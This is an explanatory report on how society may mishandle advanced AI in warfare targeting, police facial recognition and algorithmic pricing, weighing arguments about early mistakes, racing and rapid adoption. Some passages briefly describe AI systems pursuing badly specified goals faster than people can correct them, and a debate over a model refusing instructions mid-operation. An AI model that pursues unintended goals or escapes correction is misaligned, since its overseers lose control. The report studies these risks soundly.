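# Advanced AI in warfare, criminal surveillance and corporate power, and the risk that society mishandles it

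## The three uses and the steps of the argument

Advanced AI means general-purpose AI systems that match or exceed skilled people at many tasks, and the more capable systems that developers expect to build next. Armed forces already use various kinds of AI to choose targets, police use them to find suspects, and companies use them to set prices. A common worry is that society will handle these uses badly, even where the people in charge mean well, because people rarely adopt a new technology without making serious mistakes early on. The argument behind this worry has several steps, some much easier to check than others.

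### War: ranking targets

The best-documented military case is the Maven Smart System, the US military's main AI targeting software. It came out of Project Maven, which the Pentagon started in 2017 because its drones were collecting far more footage than analysts could watch. The fullest public account is *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?*, from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank.

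Computer-vision models scan live satellite and drone video and put a yellow box around anything that looks like a target. Analysts check the labels. A user then selects a target, and the software ranks the aircraft or other weapons that could hit it by time to strike, distance and fuel. The user picks one, orders the strike and watches the result, all in the same program. Users can also ask Anthropic's language model Claude questions in ordinary English and use it to look for patterns across thousands of detections.

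In the first 24 hours of the 2026 war with Iran, US forces used Maven to help strike more than 1,000 targets, about ten times what CSIS thinks was possible before. The Washington Institute's *AI Accelerated U.S. Operations in Iran* puts the total at more than 13,000 targets in 38 days, or roughly 340 a day. In exercises in 2023 and 2024, a targeting team of about 20 people matched the performance of an Iraq war team of more than 2,000. These figures measure speed and staffing, but not whether the targets were the right ones.

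Maven is a decision-support system. It ranks or recommends options, and a person checks the recommendations and approves or rejects them, a step called human review. Admiral Brad Cooper, who commands US forces in the Middle East, promised in March 2026 that humans would always make the final decision on what to shoot, according to TRT World's *US confirms use of 'advanced AI tools'*. An autonomous weapon, once activated, selects and attacks targets without further human action, so there is no human review. Such weapons may already have been used in combat. *AI Challenges for Society and Ethics* (Whittlestone and Clarke, 2022) cites a UN report that drones of this type hunted down retreating forces in Libya.

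### Policing: matching faces

In this report, "criminal surveillance" means monitoring people to prevent or solve crime. The term for monitoring done by criminals, such as a gang that uses AI to learn a victim's daily routine, is "surveillance by criminals".

London's Metropolitan Police use live facial recognition. They explain that officers point cameras at a stretch of street, and software compares each passing face with a watchlist. The software scores how similar two faces are and raises an alert when the score passes a threshold. With a lower threshold, police would catch more wanted people but also stop more innocent ones.

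On 31 August 2026 the Metropolitan Police ran live facial recognition cameras for almost eight and a half hours on Kensington Park Road, at a public event in Notting Hill. According to the force's own log, *MPS LFR Deployments 2026* (2026), the software compared an estimated 59,184 faces with a watchlist of 18,681 entries, using a threshold of 0.64. There were 43 alerts, about one for every 1,400 faces, and 26 arrests. Officers classed none of the alerts as false, though they took no action in 15 cases.

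Police can also search after the event by taking a still from a security camera or phone and looking for the same face among photographs of people they have had in custody. A person always reviews a possible match and decides whether it is correct. The same approach works on other records, such as number plates. The Metropolitan Police say they scanned more than three million faces live in a year, while Biometric Update's *London expands LFR despite weak results from rail trial* gives the police figure as 4.2 million. The two counts may cover different twelve-month periods.

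### Business: setting prices and trading

RealPage, a Texas company, sells software that recommends rents to landlords, including a product called AI Revenue Management. According to ProPublica, US prosecutors alleged that the recommendations drew on confidential data from competing landlords, and that this let landlords compete less and charge more. Critics call this "algorithmic collusion" (Rico 2025, Associated Press). If enough landlords set prices using one program that has access to all their private figures, rents can rise together without the landlords contacting each other.

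North Carolina's attorney general alleged that landlords used RealPage to price about a third of the one- and two-bedroom apartments around Charlotte, Raleigh and Durham, according to WSOC-TV's *RealPage settles with DOJ over rent pricing scheme; NC case still active*. In its settlement with the Department of Justice (2025), RealPage agreed to stop using competitors' non-public data but admitted no wrongdoing. *Realpage rent-pricing case wraps with nearly $360M to renters* (Strupp, 2026) reports that a federal court approved settlements of nearly $360 million in a separate case brought by renters. The defendants in that case also deny wrongdoing, and the court had not ruled on the claims when the renters' law firms, Scott+Scott, Robins Kaplan and Hausfeld (2026), announced the deal. The RealPage case is good evidence of how such software could work against customers, but weaker evidence of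 how much it raised rents.

This use also includes trading. Whittlestone and Clarke cite the "flash crash" of 2010, in which automated trading programs with too little oversight caused a trillion-dollar fall in share prices over about 36 minutes. They also describe a slower process that could end in lasting dominance. The companies with the largest market share have the most data, computing power and talent, so they build better products and gain more market share.

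Most of the software in these examples is not advanced AI. A face matcher, for example, does only one task. Claude is the general-purpose part of Maven and was added late. The argument is mainly about what happens as systems like Claude take over more of the work.

AI agents are already taking over a good deal of people's work. An agent is a program that takes a goal and works through the steps with little supervision, and in late 2026 agents often finish software tasks that would take a skilled person a day or more. Many technology companies say that agents now do most of their programming, under human engineers. CSIS describes an example from Palantir, which builds Maven's software, in which an agent took in drone detections and recommended next steps. Some capable models are also open-weight, meaning the developer publishes their parameters (the numbers that training produces). Anyone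 with the hardware can then run these models, and the developer cannot control who does.

### The argument, step by step

1. AI that can pick out targets, find people, and set prices or trade already exists, and more capable versions are coming.
2. Armed forces, police, governments and large companies want it.
3. People make serious mistakes with a technology while it is new, before they know how it fails in real conditions.
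4. Good intentions do not remove those mistakes.
5. In war, criminal surveillance and corporate power, a mistake or an abuse can do enormous harm, or harm that nobody can undo.

The conclusion is that society may handle these uses badly even if most of the people involved mean well.

The technology already exists, and the prediction that better versions are coming is fairly safe. Demand is also easy to document. Palantir's contract ceiling for Maven passed $1 billion in May 2025, and the Pentagon's 2027 budget request includes $2.3 billion for Maven and a companion system.

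The claim about early mistakes is also a factual claim, but it generalises from history, so a list of disasters can't establish it without a count of the launches that went fine. Individual cases can show how such mistakes happen. *A Survey of the Potential Long-term Impacts of AI* (Clarke and Whittlestone, 2022) mentions the cluster of deaths that followed when unregulated power lines spread through New York in the late nineteenth century. *Maven's dawn* (Shabibi, 2026), written for Airwars, a group that records civilian harm, describes a possible case involving Maven.

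In 2019 US special forces raided the compound of the Islamic State leader Abu Bakr al-Baghdadi in the Syrian village of Barisha. Maven had been in use in Syria for about two years. Its software detected a nearby vehicle that human observers had missed, and the ground commander called in an attack. A survivor named Barakat said that he and two friends were farm labourers driving home from an olive press. Both friends died and Barakat lost an arm. The US military rejected his claim of harm and never released the results of a second review. If his account is right, the software correctly detected a vehicle, but people misinterpreted what the detection meant. Testing the detector would not have found that error.

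The claim that good intentions do not eliminate mistakes is about cause and effect. It is harder to test because doing so requires comparing careful and careless developers in similar conditions. People who make the claim usually cite the limits of testing and the pressure from rivals to hurry.

The last step combines judgement with questions of fact about how far a harm can spread and whether anyone can reverse it. Whittlestone and Clarke observe that war, unlike finance, has no overarching authority that could enforce failsafe mechanisms. Clarke and Whittlestone add a more general difficulty, the Collingridge dilemma. A technology's effects are hard to foresee while it is still easy to change, and by the time they are clear, changing it has become slow and expensive. Martin's *Overview and Analysis of Transformative AI Misuse* sketches extreme scenarios, including accidental escalation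 between automated militaries, surveillance that begins with a genuine need and then spreads, and an AI company that no competitor or regulator can challenge. Martin rates how likely and how severe such outcomes are, but says the ratings come from intuition rather than rigorous evidence, so they are best read as a record of what people fear.

How much harm is too much is a judgement, and so is what counts as "badly" in the conclusion. The steps also don't consider how well people do these jobs without AI. Before Maven, some drone footage went unwatched. In the Iran war, an American general credited AI with cutting the time to get threat warnings to aircrews from twenty or thirty minutes to two or three seconds, according to The Washington Institute. Someone could accept all five steps and still think that using AI, mistakes included, is better than not using it. The argument supports the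 conclusion that society may mishandle these uses, but it doesn't establish that society should hold back.

### Misuse, accident and structural risk

Early mistakes are only one source of risk, and researchers often sort AI risks by cause. Much of the current vocabulary comes from *Thinking About Risks From AI* (Zwetsloot and Dafoe, 2019). At the time, most analysts divided AI risk into misuse, where people use AI unethically, most clearly with malicious motives, and accidents, where systems behave in ways nobody intended. Zwetsloot and Dafoe thought this division covered only the immediate cause of harm, the bad user or the faulty machine. They added structural risk, which is harm from the incentives and pressures a technology creates, even when nobody is malicious and nothing breaks.

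Zwetsloot and Dafoe illustrate structural risk with the railways of 1914. The trains ran as designed, but on one reading of the First World War's origins, their tightly interlocked timetables forced governments into fast, all-or-nothing decisions to mobilise, and so helped to bring on a war that many of them saw as defensive. Historians still argue over how much the railways mattered. A practical test is to ask whether the outcome would have been much the same if one person had behaved better. If so, the problem is probably structural. Zwetsloot and Dafoe compare such problems to an avalanche, where it may be more useful to ask why the slope was so steep than what set it off.

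One event can fit all three descriptions. In early 2018 an Uber self-driving car killed a person. Commentators first blamed the car's vision system, which would have made the death a simple accident. Investigators found that the car had detected the victim early enough to brake, but engineers had switched off the emergency braking. They feared that an oversensitive system would make the car look worse than competitors' cars. They also felt pressure to impress a new chief executive who was reportedly thinking of cutting the project.

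It was still an accident, since nobody wanted the car to hit anyone. It was also structural, because competition and fear for the project pushed people towards a dangerous choice that different engineers under the same pressure might well have made. Whether it was misuse depends on the definition. Running a car with its emergency brake disabled is arguably unethical, which makes it misuse under Zwetsloot and Dafoe's broad definition. A narrower and more common definition requires someone to choose a harmful end, which the engineers did not do. This report uses the narrower definition from here on, because the broad one covers almost any reckless decision and so isn't useful.

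The distinction matters because good intentions protect against misuse but do much less about the rest. Bob Work, a former US deputy defence secretary, said he thought the United States would pursue autonomous weapons only if its adversaries did so first and gained an advantage by operating "at machine speed". If every government held this cautious position but suspected the others of having started, they could all end up with the weapons anyway.

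### Five views and five questions

People who take these risks seriously still disagree about what to do. Some think that even careful developers will make serious early mistakes, which is the view closest to the argument above. Others think democracies should adopt AI quickly, before their rivals gain an advantage. A third group would rule out some uses in advance, whatever the benefit. A fourth trusts institutions to learn from mistakes as they go, and a fifth thinks the main danger is concentrated control, with force, information or wealth passing to fewer people. Many people hold several of these views at once.

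Part of the disagreement is about values, and evidence won't settle it. A good deal of the rest turns on five questions of fact:

- Does human review catch errors in military targeting?
- Does surveillance against crime stay accurate, and stay limited to the purpose that justified it?
- Does AI give companies lasting economic dominance?
- Can developers control how other people use their systems?
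- Do people notice early mistakes, and correct them in time?

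## The view that even careful developers will make serious early mistakes

People who hold this view think that even a sensible, well-funded developer with good motives would get important things wrong. They give several reasons, most of which predate today's AI and come from writing about missile defence, nuclear power and telephone tapping. The reasons don't depend on each other, so someone can reject one and accept the rest.

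### The first real use is the first real test

In March 1983 President Reagan asked American scientists to make nuclear missiles "impotent and obsolete". The programme that followed, the Strategic Defense Initiative (SDI), needed software to detect an attack, track the missiles, tell warheads from decoys and assign a weapon to each target. David Parnas, a computer scientist who had worked on military aircraft software for more than eight years, sat on the panel advising on that software. He resigned in June 1985 because he thought nobody could ever have good grounds to trust it, as he explained in *Software Aspects of Strategic Defense Systems* (1985). He did not object to defence work itself.

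Parnas began by contrasting software with older kinds of engineering. In a traditional electrical or mechanical system, a small change in input causes a small change in output, so engineers who test a few points can be fairly sure about the points in between. But a slightly different input can send a program down a different branch, and a large program has far too many possible states to test them all. Programmers get by through trial and error, writing a program, running it, fixing what breaks, and releasing it once new errors turn up slowly enough to satisfy their managers. They then continue fixing it in the field. Parnas mentioned helicopters that took programmers to Navy ships, and debugging notes on the walls of trucks that held computers in Vietnam.

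Engineers on the Strategic Defense Initiative (SDI) couldn't stage a realistic nuclear attack beforehand. The enemy would choose the decoys and could change them on the day, and the battle would end before anyone could repair a bug. *Why We Would Never Trust the SDI Software* (Parnas, 1986) argues that a government that can't trust its missile shield can't give up nuclear deterrence, so the shield fails at its purpose even if the software would in fact have worked.

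Supporters of SDI replied that testing such software might take new techniques, but that a determined effort could produce them. Techniques have improved. In 1985 Parnas had seen mathematical proofs of correctness only for programs well under 500 lines, and computers now check far larger proofs. But as Parnas also argued, a proof only shows that a program meets its specification. If the designers guess wrong about the decoys, a program proved correct will still shoot at the wrong targets.

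The argument is stronger for AI systems that get less practice in real conditions. London's police can run face-matching cameras week after week, count the false alerts and change the threshold. A system that advises a government in the first hour of a war between nuclear powers gets no such practice, and the people who design exercises for it can only guess what the other side will do.

Parnas didn't expect AI to help. Much of the AI he knew consisted of rules copied from human experts, and he distrusted those programs because nobody could tell when they would fail. Today's models learn from data instead, but his complaint still applies. *Managing extreme AI risks amid rapid progress* (Bengio, Hinton and colleagues, 2024) says that AI systems behave unpredictably in new situations and that developers can so far test large models only by trial and error. A test can show that a model has a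 dangerous ability but can't reliably show that it lacks one, because a slightly different setting or extra training after the test may bring the ability out.

### Harm becomes clear when it is expensive to fix

The Collingridge dilemma comes from *The Social Control of Technology* (1980), by David Collingridge, a British scholar of technology policy. Early on, people know too little to justify controlling a technology, and later, control is "costly and slow" (quoted by Genus and Stirling in *Collingridge and the dilemma of control*).

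A regulator who wants to restrict a new product has to show that the restriction's benefits outweigh its drawbacks, but the best evidence would be the harm that the restriction is supposed to prevent. This problem affects careful people as much as careless ones.

The second half is about dependence, which Collingridge called entrenchment. People and businesses adapt to the technology until removing it would hurt them. In one of his examples, energy planners who feared a shortage forecast high demand and built large power stations to meet it. Consumers then used the extra electricity, and the forecasts came true. Each decision looked prudent, but together they made the country dependent on one kind of supply.

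An army could face the same problem. If it dismissed most of its targeting analysts because Maven needs so few, training replacements would take years, so the army would have a strong reason to keep using the software even after finding a serious flaw in it.

Collingridge thought some technologies were much worse than others in this respect. His warning signs were long construction times, large units, high capital costs and dependence on special infrastructure, and he found them in nuclear power, high-rise housing and the US space shuttle. Large AI data centres fit that description well, but a face-matching program that a police force can drop at the end of a contract doesn't, unless the force has reorganised its work around it.

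Regulators have controlled some new technologies despite the dilemma, which people sometimes quote as proof that control is impossible. *Social Control of Technological Risks*, an article in the *UCLA Law Review*, sorts past cases by what regulators knew and what they could do. Many new technologies cause harm in familiar ways, for example by releasing a known pollutant, so regulators can roughly predict the harm. Civil aviation and nuclear power are harder to analyse, but a fairly small number of skilled operators run them and have built in many layers of protection. A newly discovered way of causing harm is a better predictor of trouble than a new technology.

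On this account, AI is hard to regulate because it is loosely defined. The article notes that when one name covers many activities, a rule can easily apply to the wrong ones. Regulation is also harder for a general capability like AI, whose effects depend on how people respond to it. Still, the three uses involve both old and new harms. Courts already have remedies for wrongful arrest, for example, while two automated forces misreading each other's movements would be a much newer problem.

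### The builder does not choose the use

In *Computer Power and Human Reason* (1976), the MIT computer scientist Joseph Weizenbaum objected to research on speech recognition. According to *And finally …*, a University of St Andrews lecture summary, he thought the technology might cost too much even for a large hospital, the Navy might use it to control ships by voice, and somebody might build listening machines to monitor telephones.

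John McCarthy, a founder of AI research, reviewed Weizenbaum's book harshly. He read it as accusing the Defense Department of funding speech recognition research so that it could listen to telephone calls. In *A Response to John McCarthy*, Weizenbaum (1976) denied having said this. He wrote that the department wanted an automated battlefield. He claimed that once speech recognition existed, large organisations such as the government would use it for snooping, regardless of why it was built.

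Weizenbaum had some evidence for this concern. The *New York Times* had reported in August 1975 that the National Security Agency (NSA) was intercepting virtually all cable, telex and other non-telephone messages leaving the United States, and sorting them by computer. He thought telephone calls had escaped only because computers couldn't yet understand speech. The NSA already had the motive and much of the equipment, so a researcher who developed speech recognition for some harmless purpose would be supplying the technology it lacked.

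Weizenbaum makes a strong argument about what developers can't control, but a weaker one about whether they should stop. He was wrong about the cost. Speech recognition became cheap, and people now use it to dictate letters and caption films. From his reasoning we can predict that an unwelcome use will appear, but not how it compares with the welcome ones.

In *Taxonomy of Pathways to Dangerous Artificial Intelligence* (2015), Roman Yampolskiy, a computer scientist at the University of Louisville, listed groups that might want dangerous AI. Militaries might build cyberweapons and robot soldiers to achieve dominance. Governments might use AI to control their people or bring down other governments, and companies might use it to gain a monopoly illegally. Criminals might have AI systems act for them, to avoid the risk and the blame. The list closely matches the worries about war, surveillance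 and corporate power, but Yampolskiy classed these uses as deliberate harm and put designers' mistakes in a separate category. The list includes no estimate of how often such misuse happens.

In such cases the software works, but the developer has misjudged who will get hold of it or what they will want to do with it. Many developers promise to limit how customers use their models, though whether those promises hold is a separate factual question.

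### Machines can act before people can correct them

Norbert Wiener, the mathematician who founded cybernetics, warned in *Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation*, published in *Science* (Wiener, 1960), that machines which learn may develop "unforeseen strategies at rates that baffle their programmers". He accepted that people might eventually understand everything such a machine did. But if that understanding comes after the machine has acted, it is too late to help them control it, just as a driver can notice a wall too late to brake.

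If a machine acts too fast for anyone to interrupt it, its purpose has to be right from the start, and people are bad at stating purposes completely. Wiener's example was a machine that learns strategy from war games. If the rules for winning the game differ from what the country wants, the machine may find a policy that wins on points but sacrifices everything else, including the country's survival.

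Arthur Samuel, an IBM engineer, replied to Wiener in *Science* a few months later. Samuel had written a draughts program that learned to beat him, but he thought Wiener had made such machines sound more mysterious than they were. He argued that a machine is not a genie and has no will of its own, and that any aim it seems to have is one the programmer gave it or one it worked out from the programmer's rules.

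Even if Samuel is right about all of that, he hasn't answered the warning. Wiener's war machine needs no will, because it follows a badly stated aim exactly as its programmer wrote it, faster than anyone can step in. The idea that programmers supply the rules also fits modern AI less well than it fitted Samuel's draughts program. As Bengio and colleagues explain, developers train a system with a reward signal, a score for good behaviour, that usually fails to capture everything they intend. The training data never cover every situation either. So even well-meaning developers may end up with a system that pursues goals nobody chose.

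In the 2010 flash crash, trading programs did their damage too fast for people to deliberate much. Exchanges can reduce this danger with rules, set in advance, that automatically halt trading when prices move too quickly, but two armies at war have no comparable authority above them to halt the fighting.

### Several careful developers decide separately

Suppose that releasing a certain AI system would do more harm than good, but that this is hard to tell. Five developers can each build it. All five mean well and test it carefully, but each has a 10% chance of wrongly judging it safe. If their judgements are independent, the chance that all five get it right is 0.9⁵, or about 59%, so there is about a 41% chance that at least one of them releases it. With ten equally careful developers, that chance rises to about 65%.

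Nick Bostrom, Thomas Douglas and Anders Sandberg named the unilateralist's curse in *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity* (2016). It arises when several people share a goal, any one of them can act alone, and each has to judge whether acting is a good idea. The most optimistic person ends up deciding for everyone, and that person is often the one who has misjudged.

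Real developers don't judge independently, because they read the same research, hire from the same universities and may use the same safety tests. As a simple example, suppose that all five developers rely on one shared test half the time and judge separately otherwise, and that the shared test is wrong 10% of the time.

| How the five developers judge | Chance that at least one releases | Chance that all five release |
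|---|---|---|
| Separately | 41% | 0.001% |
| By a shared test half the time | about 25% | about 5% |
| Always by a shared test | 10% | 10% |

Shared judgement makes mistakes less likely, but when someone does make one, the others tend to make it too, which could be worse. If only one police force in five buys a bad face matcher, comparison with the other four may expose the problem, but no such comparison is possible if all five buy it after reading the same favourable test.

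Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg suggested that a developer who is alone in wanting to go ahead should treat the others' restraint as evidence against it. If four competent groups have looked at the same system and held back, the fifth has probably missed something. But the fifth can usually think of another explanation, such as a rival's lack of money or nerve. Deferring to the others can also block a good idea that only one group has understood.

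The calculation also assumes that one release is enough to cause the harm. That is plausible for an open-weight model with a dangerous ability, since its developer can't recall the copies, but much less so for a rent-setting program, which a court can order the company to change.

### Competition makes caution costly

The five developers in that example weren't competing. *Racing to the precipice* (2013), by Stuart Armstrong, Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman, is a mathematical model of several teams racing to build the first very powerful AI. Each team has a fixed capability score and chooses a safety level *s* between 0 and 1. Precautions slow a team down, so the team with the highest capability score minus safety level wins. The winner's AI then causes a disaster with probability 1 − *s*.

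A team scores 1 if it wins and avoids disaster, and 0 if a disaster happens, whoever wins. If a rival wins safely, the team scores 1 − *e*, where *e* is enmity. Enmity runs from 0, when a team doesn't mind losing, to 1, when it thinks a rival's victory is as bad as a disaster.

The simplest case has two teams that know each other's scores, with the leader ahead by a gap *d*:

1. If the leader chooses safety level *s*, the follower can win by choosing a level just below *s* − *d*. Its expected score is then about *s* − *d*.
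2. If the follower lets the leader win, its expected score is *s*(1 − *e*).
3. Cutting corners to win therefore pays whenever *s* − *d* is greater than *s*(1 − *e*), which simplifies to *s* greater than *d*/*e*.

No team wants a disaster, but the leader can't raise its safety level above *d*/*e*, its lead divided by the enmity between teams, without inviting the follower to overtake. With a lead of 0.2 and total enmity, the leader chooses a safety level of 0.2, and the chance of disaster is 80%. Halving the enmity lowers that chance to 60%. If enmity is 0.2 or lower, the leader can take every precaution and still win.

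Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman found that more teams and more enmity between them can increase the danger, especially when skimping on safety affects who wins more than skill does. More surprisingly, information can also increase the danger. When teams in a close race know their own and their rivals' capabilities, they can see exactly how much safety they would have to give up to win.

The model's main assumption is that there is a single prize, but most AI markets don't work that way. A company that loses one Pentagon contract can bid for the next, and a supplier may lose customers if its software kills the wrong people. The model also leaves out regulators, who could set a minimum safety level for everyone. It describes a race for a decisive military advantage better than the sale of rent-setting software.

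Bengio and colleagues describe a slower form of the same pressure. As AI systems become faster and cheaper than human workers, companies, governments and militaries may feel forced to employ fewer people to check the systems' decisions, because rivals that do so will get ahead. Each cut may look reasonable by itself. The Uber engineers who switched off emergency braking were under similar pressure.

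In the racing model, a bigger lead leaves more room for precautions. Richard Danzig, a former US Navy secretary, questioned in *Technology Roulette* (2018) whether a military lead brings that kind of safety. He expected complex and unfamiliar military technologies to produce accidents, unforeseen interactions and openings for sabotage, and the US military to lose control of some of what it built. A lead may deter attacks, but it can't deter accidents, and an accident in a weaker country's forces can also hurt everyone else. Danzig wanted the United States to plan for such failures and discuss them with both adversaries and allies.

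### How bad the mistakes might be

All these mechanisms make early mistakes more likely, but they don't imply that the mistakes will be catastrophic. That depends on how many people one error can reach, whether someone notices it, and whether anyone can undo it. If Barakat's account is right, the attack on the vehicle at Barisha was a grave and irreversible mistake, but it didn't spread.

Nuclear power is a useful comparison because people expected the worst from it. The sociologist Charles Perrow argued that catastrophic accidents are normal in systems as complicated and tightly connected as a reactor. *Social Control of Technological Risks* compares such expectations with the record. The partial meltdown at Three Mile Island in 1979 exposed the public to so little radiation that the projected number of deaths is zero. Chernobyl killed about 35 people soon afterwards and is projected to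 cause about 4,000 later cancer deaths. Serious errors in the same industry led to very different amounts of harm, partly because of reactor design and the emergency response. As the article acknowledges, though, a few quiet decades can't prove that a rare disaster won't happen.

No comparable record exists for advanced AI, so researchers have asked experts. The largest recent attempt to compare AI risks is *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026). It is a Delphi study, in which a panel answers the same questions several times and sees the others' anonymous answers and reasons between rounds. The study recruited 272 experts from 37 countries for three rounds between September and November 2025, and 214 completed all three.

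The experts considered 24 kinds of risk and rated only those they knew about. For each one, they divided 100 percentage points among five levels of harm over the next five years, from negligible to catastrophic. Catastrophic meant, for example, more than a million deaths, more than $100 billion in financial losses, or civilisation-scale damage to something like democracy. They did this twice, first assuming that governments and companies would carry on as they were, and then assuming that they would take practical, cost-effective precautions.

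| Risk | Average chance of catastrophe by late 2030, business as usual | With practical precautions |
|---|---|---|
| Weapons and cyberattacks | 21% | 12% |
| Power centralization | 18% | 11% |
| Competitive dynamics | 17% | 7% |

Saeri and colleagues warn that these figures summarise what the panel believes and are not calibrated frequencies. The 95% intervals are also wide, from about 15% to 28% for weapons and cyberattacks and from about 12% to 25% for power centralization. They overlap so much that the order of the two means little.

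The figures may be too high. People who volunteer for a survey about AI risk may worry about it more than their colleagues do, and subject experts often give extreme outcomes much higher probabilities than people with a good forecasting record do. Forecasting tournaments have put the chance of catastrophe by 2030 between 0.01% and 0.35%, but with a far stricter definition, which in one case required 800 million deaths. Under the Delphi definition, a cyberattack that cost $100 billion and killed nobody would count. On the other hand, the experts answered before the war with Iran and before a year of very fast progress in AI, and some might give higher numbers now.

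The top line of the table, weapons and cyberattacks, is mostly an estimate of deliberate misuse, so it also tells us little about early mistakes. The category closest to the argument here is competitive dynamics, where developers or states in a race release unsafe and error-prone systems. Precautions reduced that estimate by about ten percentage points, one of the largest falls in the study. The panel may have thought that rushed releases are easier to prevent than most other dangers, though a high estimate also has more room to fall.

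## The view that democracies should adopt AI quickly

People who hold this view mostly accept that haste causes mistakes. They think delay costs more, because an enemy can take advantage of it.

On 9 January 2026 Pete Hegseth, the US defence secretary, signed an *Artificial Intelligence Strategy* for the Pentagon, which the Trump administration calls the Department of War. In the memorandum, he describes military AI as a race and tells senior leaders that moving too slowly is more dangerous than "imperfect alignment" (Department of War, 2026). Alignment usually means how closely an AI system's behaviour matches what people intend. Hegseth didn't define the term, put a number on either risk, or say how much misalignment would be too much.

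Hegseth ordered the department's AI office to arrange for new commercial models to reach the forces within 30 days of their public release, and to report every month on how fast its main projects are moving. A "Barrier Removal Board" can waive requirements that aren't in a statute. He also wants to eliminate "blockers" to testing, certification and hiring, among other things. That could mean testing faster or testing less, but his list ends with "other policies that inhibit rapid experimentation and fielding", which suggests at least some reduction in testing.

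Inkstick's *The Pentagon's AI Surge Is a Reckless, Unviable Defense Strategy* objects that the department now judges success by how quickly it adopts technology and ignores the technology's reliability. That is slightly unfair, because Hegseth also asked for measures of "mission impact", though he didn't ask for a count of errors.

### Rivals will adopt AI anyway

According to the argument from rivalry, a democracy can't stop AI weapons from existing by declining to build them, and can only decide whether its enemies will be the only ones to have them.

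Palantir published a blunt version of this view in April 2026, in 22 points from a book by its chief executive, Alex Karp, and a colleague, Nicholas Zamiska. Karp and Zamiska expect AI to be the basis of the next era of deterrence, and say that America's adversaries "will not pause to indulge in theatrical debates" about AI weapons, according to *Palantir published a mini manifesto calling some cultures 'harmful' and 'middling'* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026). Cameron Stanley, the Pentagon's AI chief, made a similar argument in September. Dario Amodei, who runs Anthropic, had just called for slower progress in AI, with support from Elon Musk and OpenAI's Sam Altman. Stanley replied that "unilateral disarmament is the wrong approach", according to MeriTalk's *Pentagon Official*.

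The Cipher Brief's *The AI Race Won't Be Won by the Best Model* (2026) cites the US intelligence agencies' annual threat assessment, which names China as the most capable competitor and says it aims to overtake the United States in AI by 2030. The article puts the best open Chinese models only three to seven months behind American ones, while armed forces take years to absorb a new technology. So the military that adopts AI faster may win, even if its models are slightly worse. Elbaum's *The Pentagon's AI Edge Is Being Distilled Away* (2026) adds that rivals can catch up without breaking into Pentagon systems, by copying what they need from publicly released models.

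Drones are the best evidence that slow adoption does harm. Emil Michael, the Pentagon's technology chief, admitted in November 2026 that the United States had been unprepared for the drone warfare in Ukraine. He said that the country made about 1,000 drones under the previous administration and now has about 500,000, while Ukraine expects to build at least eight million this year, according to Hindustan Times' *U.S. Was Unprepared for Drone Warfare, Pentagon's Emil Michael Says*. But Michael explained the lack of preparation by saying "we just didn't imagine it", a problem that shorter tests wouldn't have solved.

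Stanley's phrase also applies to only some of the proposals for slowing down. It describes a bill that Senator Bernie Sanders introduced the same day, which would pause advanced AI development until safeguards are in place, but not his call for an international agreement in which rivals would pause together.

### Better information could mean fewer dead bystanders

Palmer Luckey, the founder of the weapons company Anduril, thinks that refusing AI can be the less ethical choice. In TechRadar's *Quote of the day by Anduril CEO Palmer Luckey*, he argues that anyone who kills people should minimise the harm to others, so there is "no moral high ground in using inferior technology", even if it lets a country say that no robot decides who dies.

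In an interview with the Hoover Institution (2026), Luckey gave the example of telling a Chinese destroyer from a fishing boat. A destroyer has its own heat signature, outline, radio emissions and wake, and he said he would bet his life on software that checks all of them. He also said people wrongly imagine that weapons software behaves like a chatbot. Engineers can build software for a fighter jet that responds the same way every time.

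This is persuasive when the target is a destroyer, but much less so when it is a house, or a vehicle like the one at Barisha, where the hard part was knowing who was inside. Software that always responds the same way will also repeat the same mistake. Hegseth's strategy also goes well beyond the kind of software Luckey was defending, since one of its projects would use AI agents for everything from planning campaigns to carrying out strikes. Luckey told listeners to take his words with "a pound of salt" because he makes billions selling weapons.

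Greater precision per strike may not reduce total harm, either. If AI halved the civilian deaths per strike but let an army strike ten times as often, the army would kill five times as many civilians, unless the faster campaign also ended the war sooner.

Officials describe AI's current role in targeting so differently that it is hard to say how much it contributes. Stanley told a House hearing in May 2026 that "what once took days now takes seconds", according to IANS's *AI arms race drives Pentagon overhaul*. In November Michael said that developing targets still relied more on intelligence reports, satellite images and human investigation than on AI.

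### Elected governments should decide what is allowed

Anthropic refused to let the Pentagon use its models for mass domestic surveillance or fully autonomous weapons. Michael, the Pentagon's CTO, told reporters that Congress passes laws, the president signs them and agencies write the regulations, so a company that adds its own restrictions is making policy that nobody voted for. He called this "not democratic", according to Breaking Defense's *Pentagon CTO says it's 'not democratic' for Anthropic to limit military use* (2026). He said he did want guardrails, but ones designed for military work.

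Luckey went further, saying that a defence company that uses criteria beyond the law to choose its customers gives executives control of foreign policy, which he called a "corporatocracy" (Angelo, 2026, *Palmer Luckey says Silicon Valley has the Pentagon all wrong*).

Michael said he had realised that a model might refuse an instruction in the middle of an operation and leave troops at risk (Ma, 2026, *Top Pentagon official recalls the 'whoa moment'*). He wanted several suppliers on identical terms. Hegseth's strategy requires the department's AI contracts to permit "any lawful use", which means the government may use a model for anything the law allows. This standard is better known as "all lawful uses". Eight companies have since accepted similar wording for classified work, according to the Washington Examiner's *Understanding the Pentagon's push to become an 'AI-first fighting force'*.

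The democratic argument is serious because voters can remove a president but not a chief executive, but it is weaker where the law is out of date. The Cipher Brief's *AI, Autonomous Weapons and the Pentagon's $55 Billion Bet on Future War* quotes Senator Joni Ernst, a Republican who chairs a subcommittee on military technology, as saying in May that the Pentagon was combining AI targeting with autonomous munitions at a pace its weapons directive "was not designed to contemplate". That directive is the department's own policy, and Michael pointed to department regulations of this kind when he cited safeguards on autonomy. Yet Hegseth had just given a board the power to waive non-statutory requirements. The strategy doesn't say whether that power extends to the weapons directive.

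The argument also supports a government's right to buy elsewhere more clearly than a right to make companies cooperate. The Information's *Pentagon's Emil Michael Vows Export Controls if AI Labs Don't Cooperate* reports that by October Michael had vowed to use export controls and other executive powers against companies that don't work with the government. The argument doesn't require a government to adopt AI quickly either, since an elected government could equally decide to go slowly.

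### Police who refuse effective tools leave crimes unsolved

The case for police technology starts with the victims of violent crime. In *The Technological Republic, in brief*, Palantir's summary of the book, Karp and Zamiska complain that many American politicians have "essentially shrugged" at such crime. They want Silicon Valley to help address it and politicians to take the risk of experimenting. Palantir sells software to law enforcement, so it would profit if this advice were followed.

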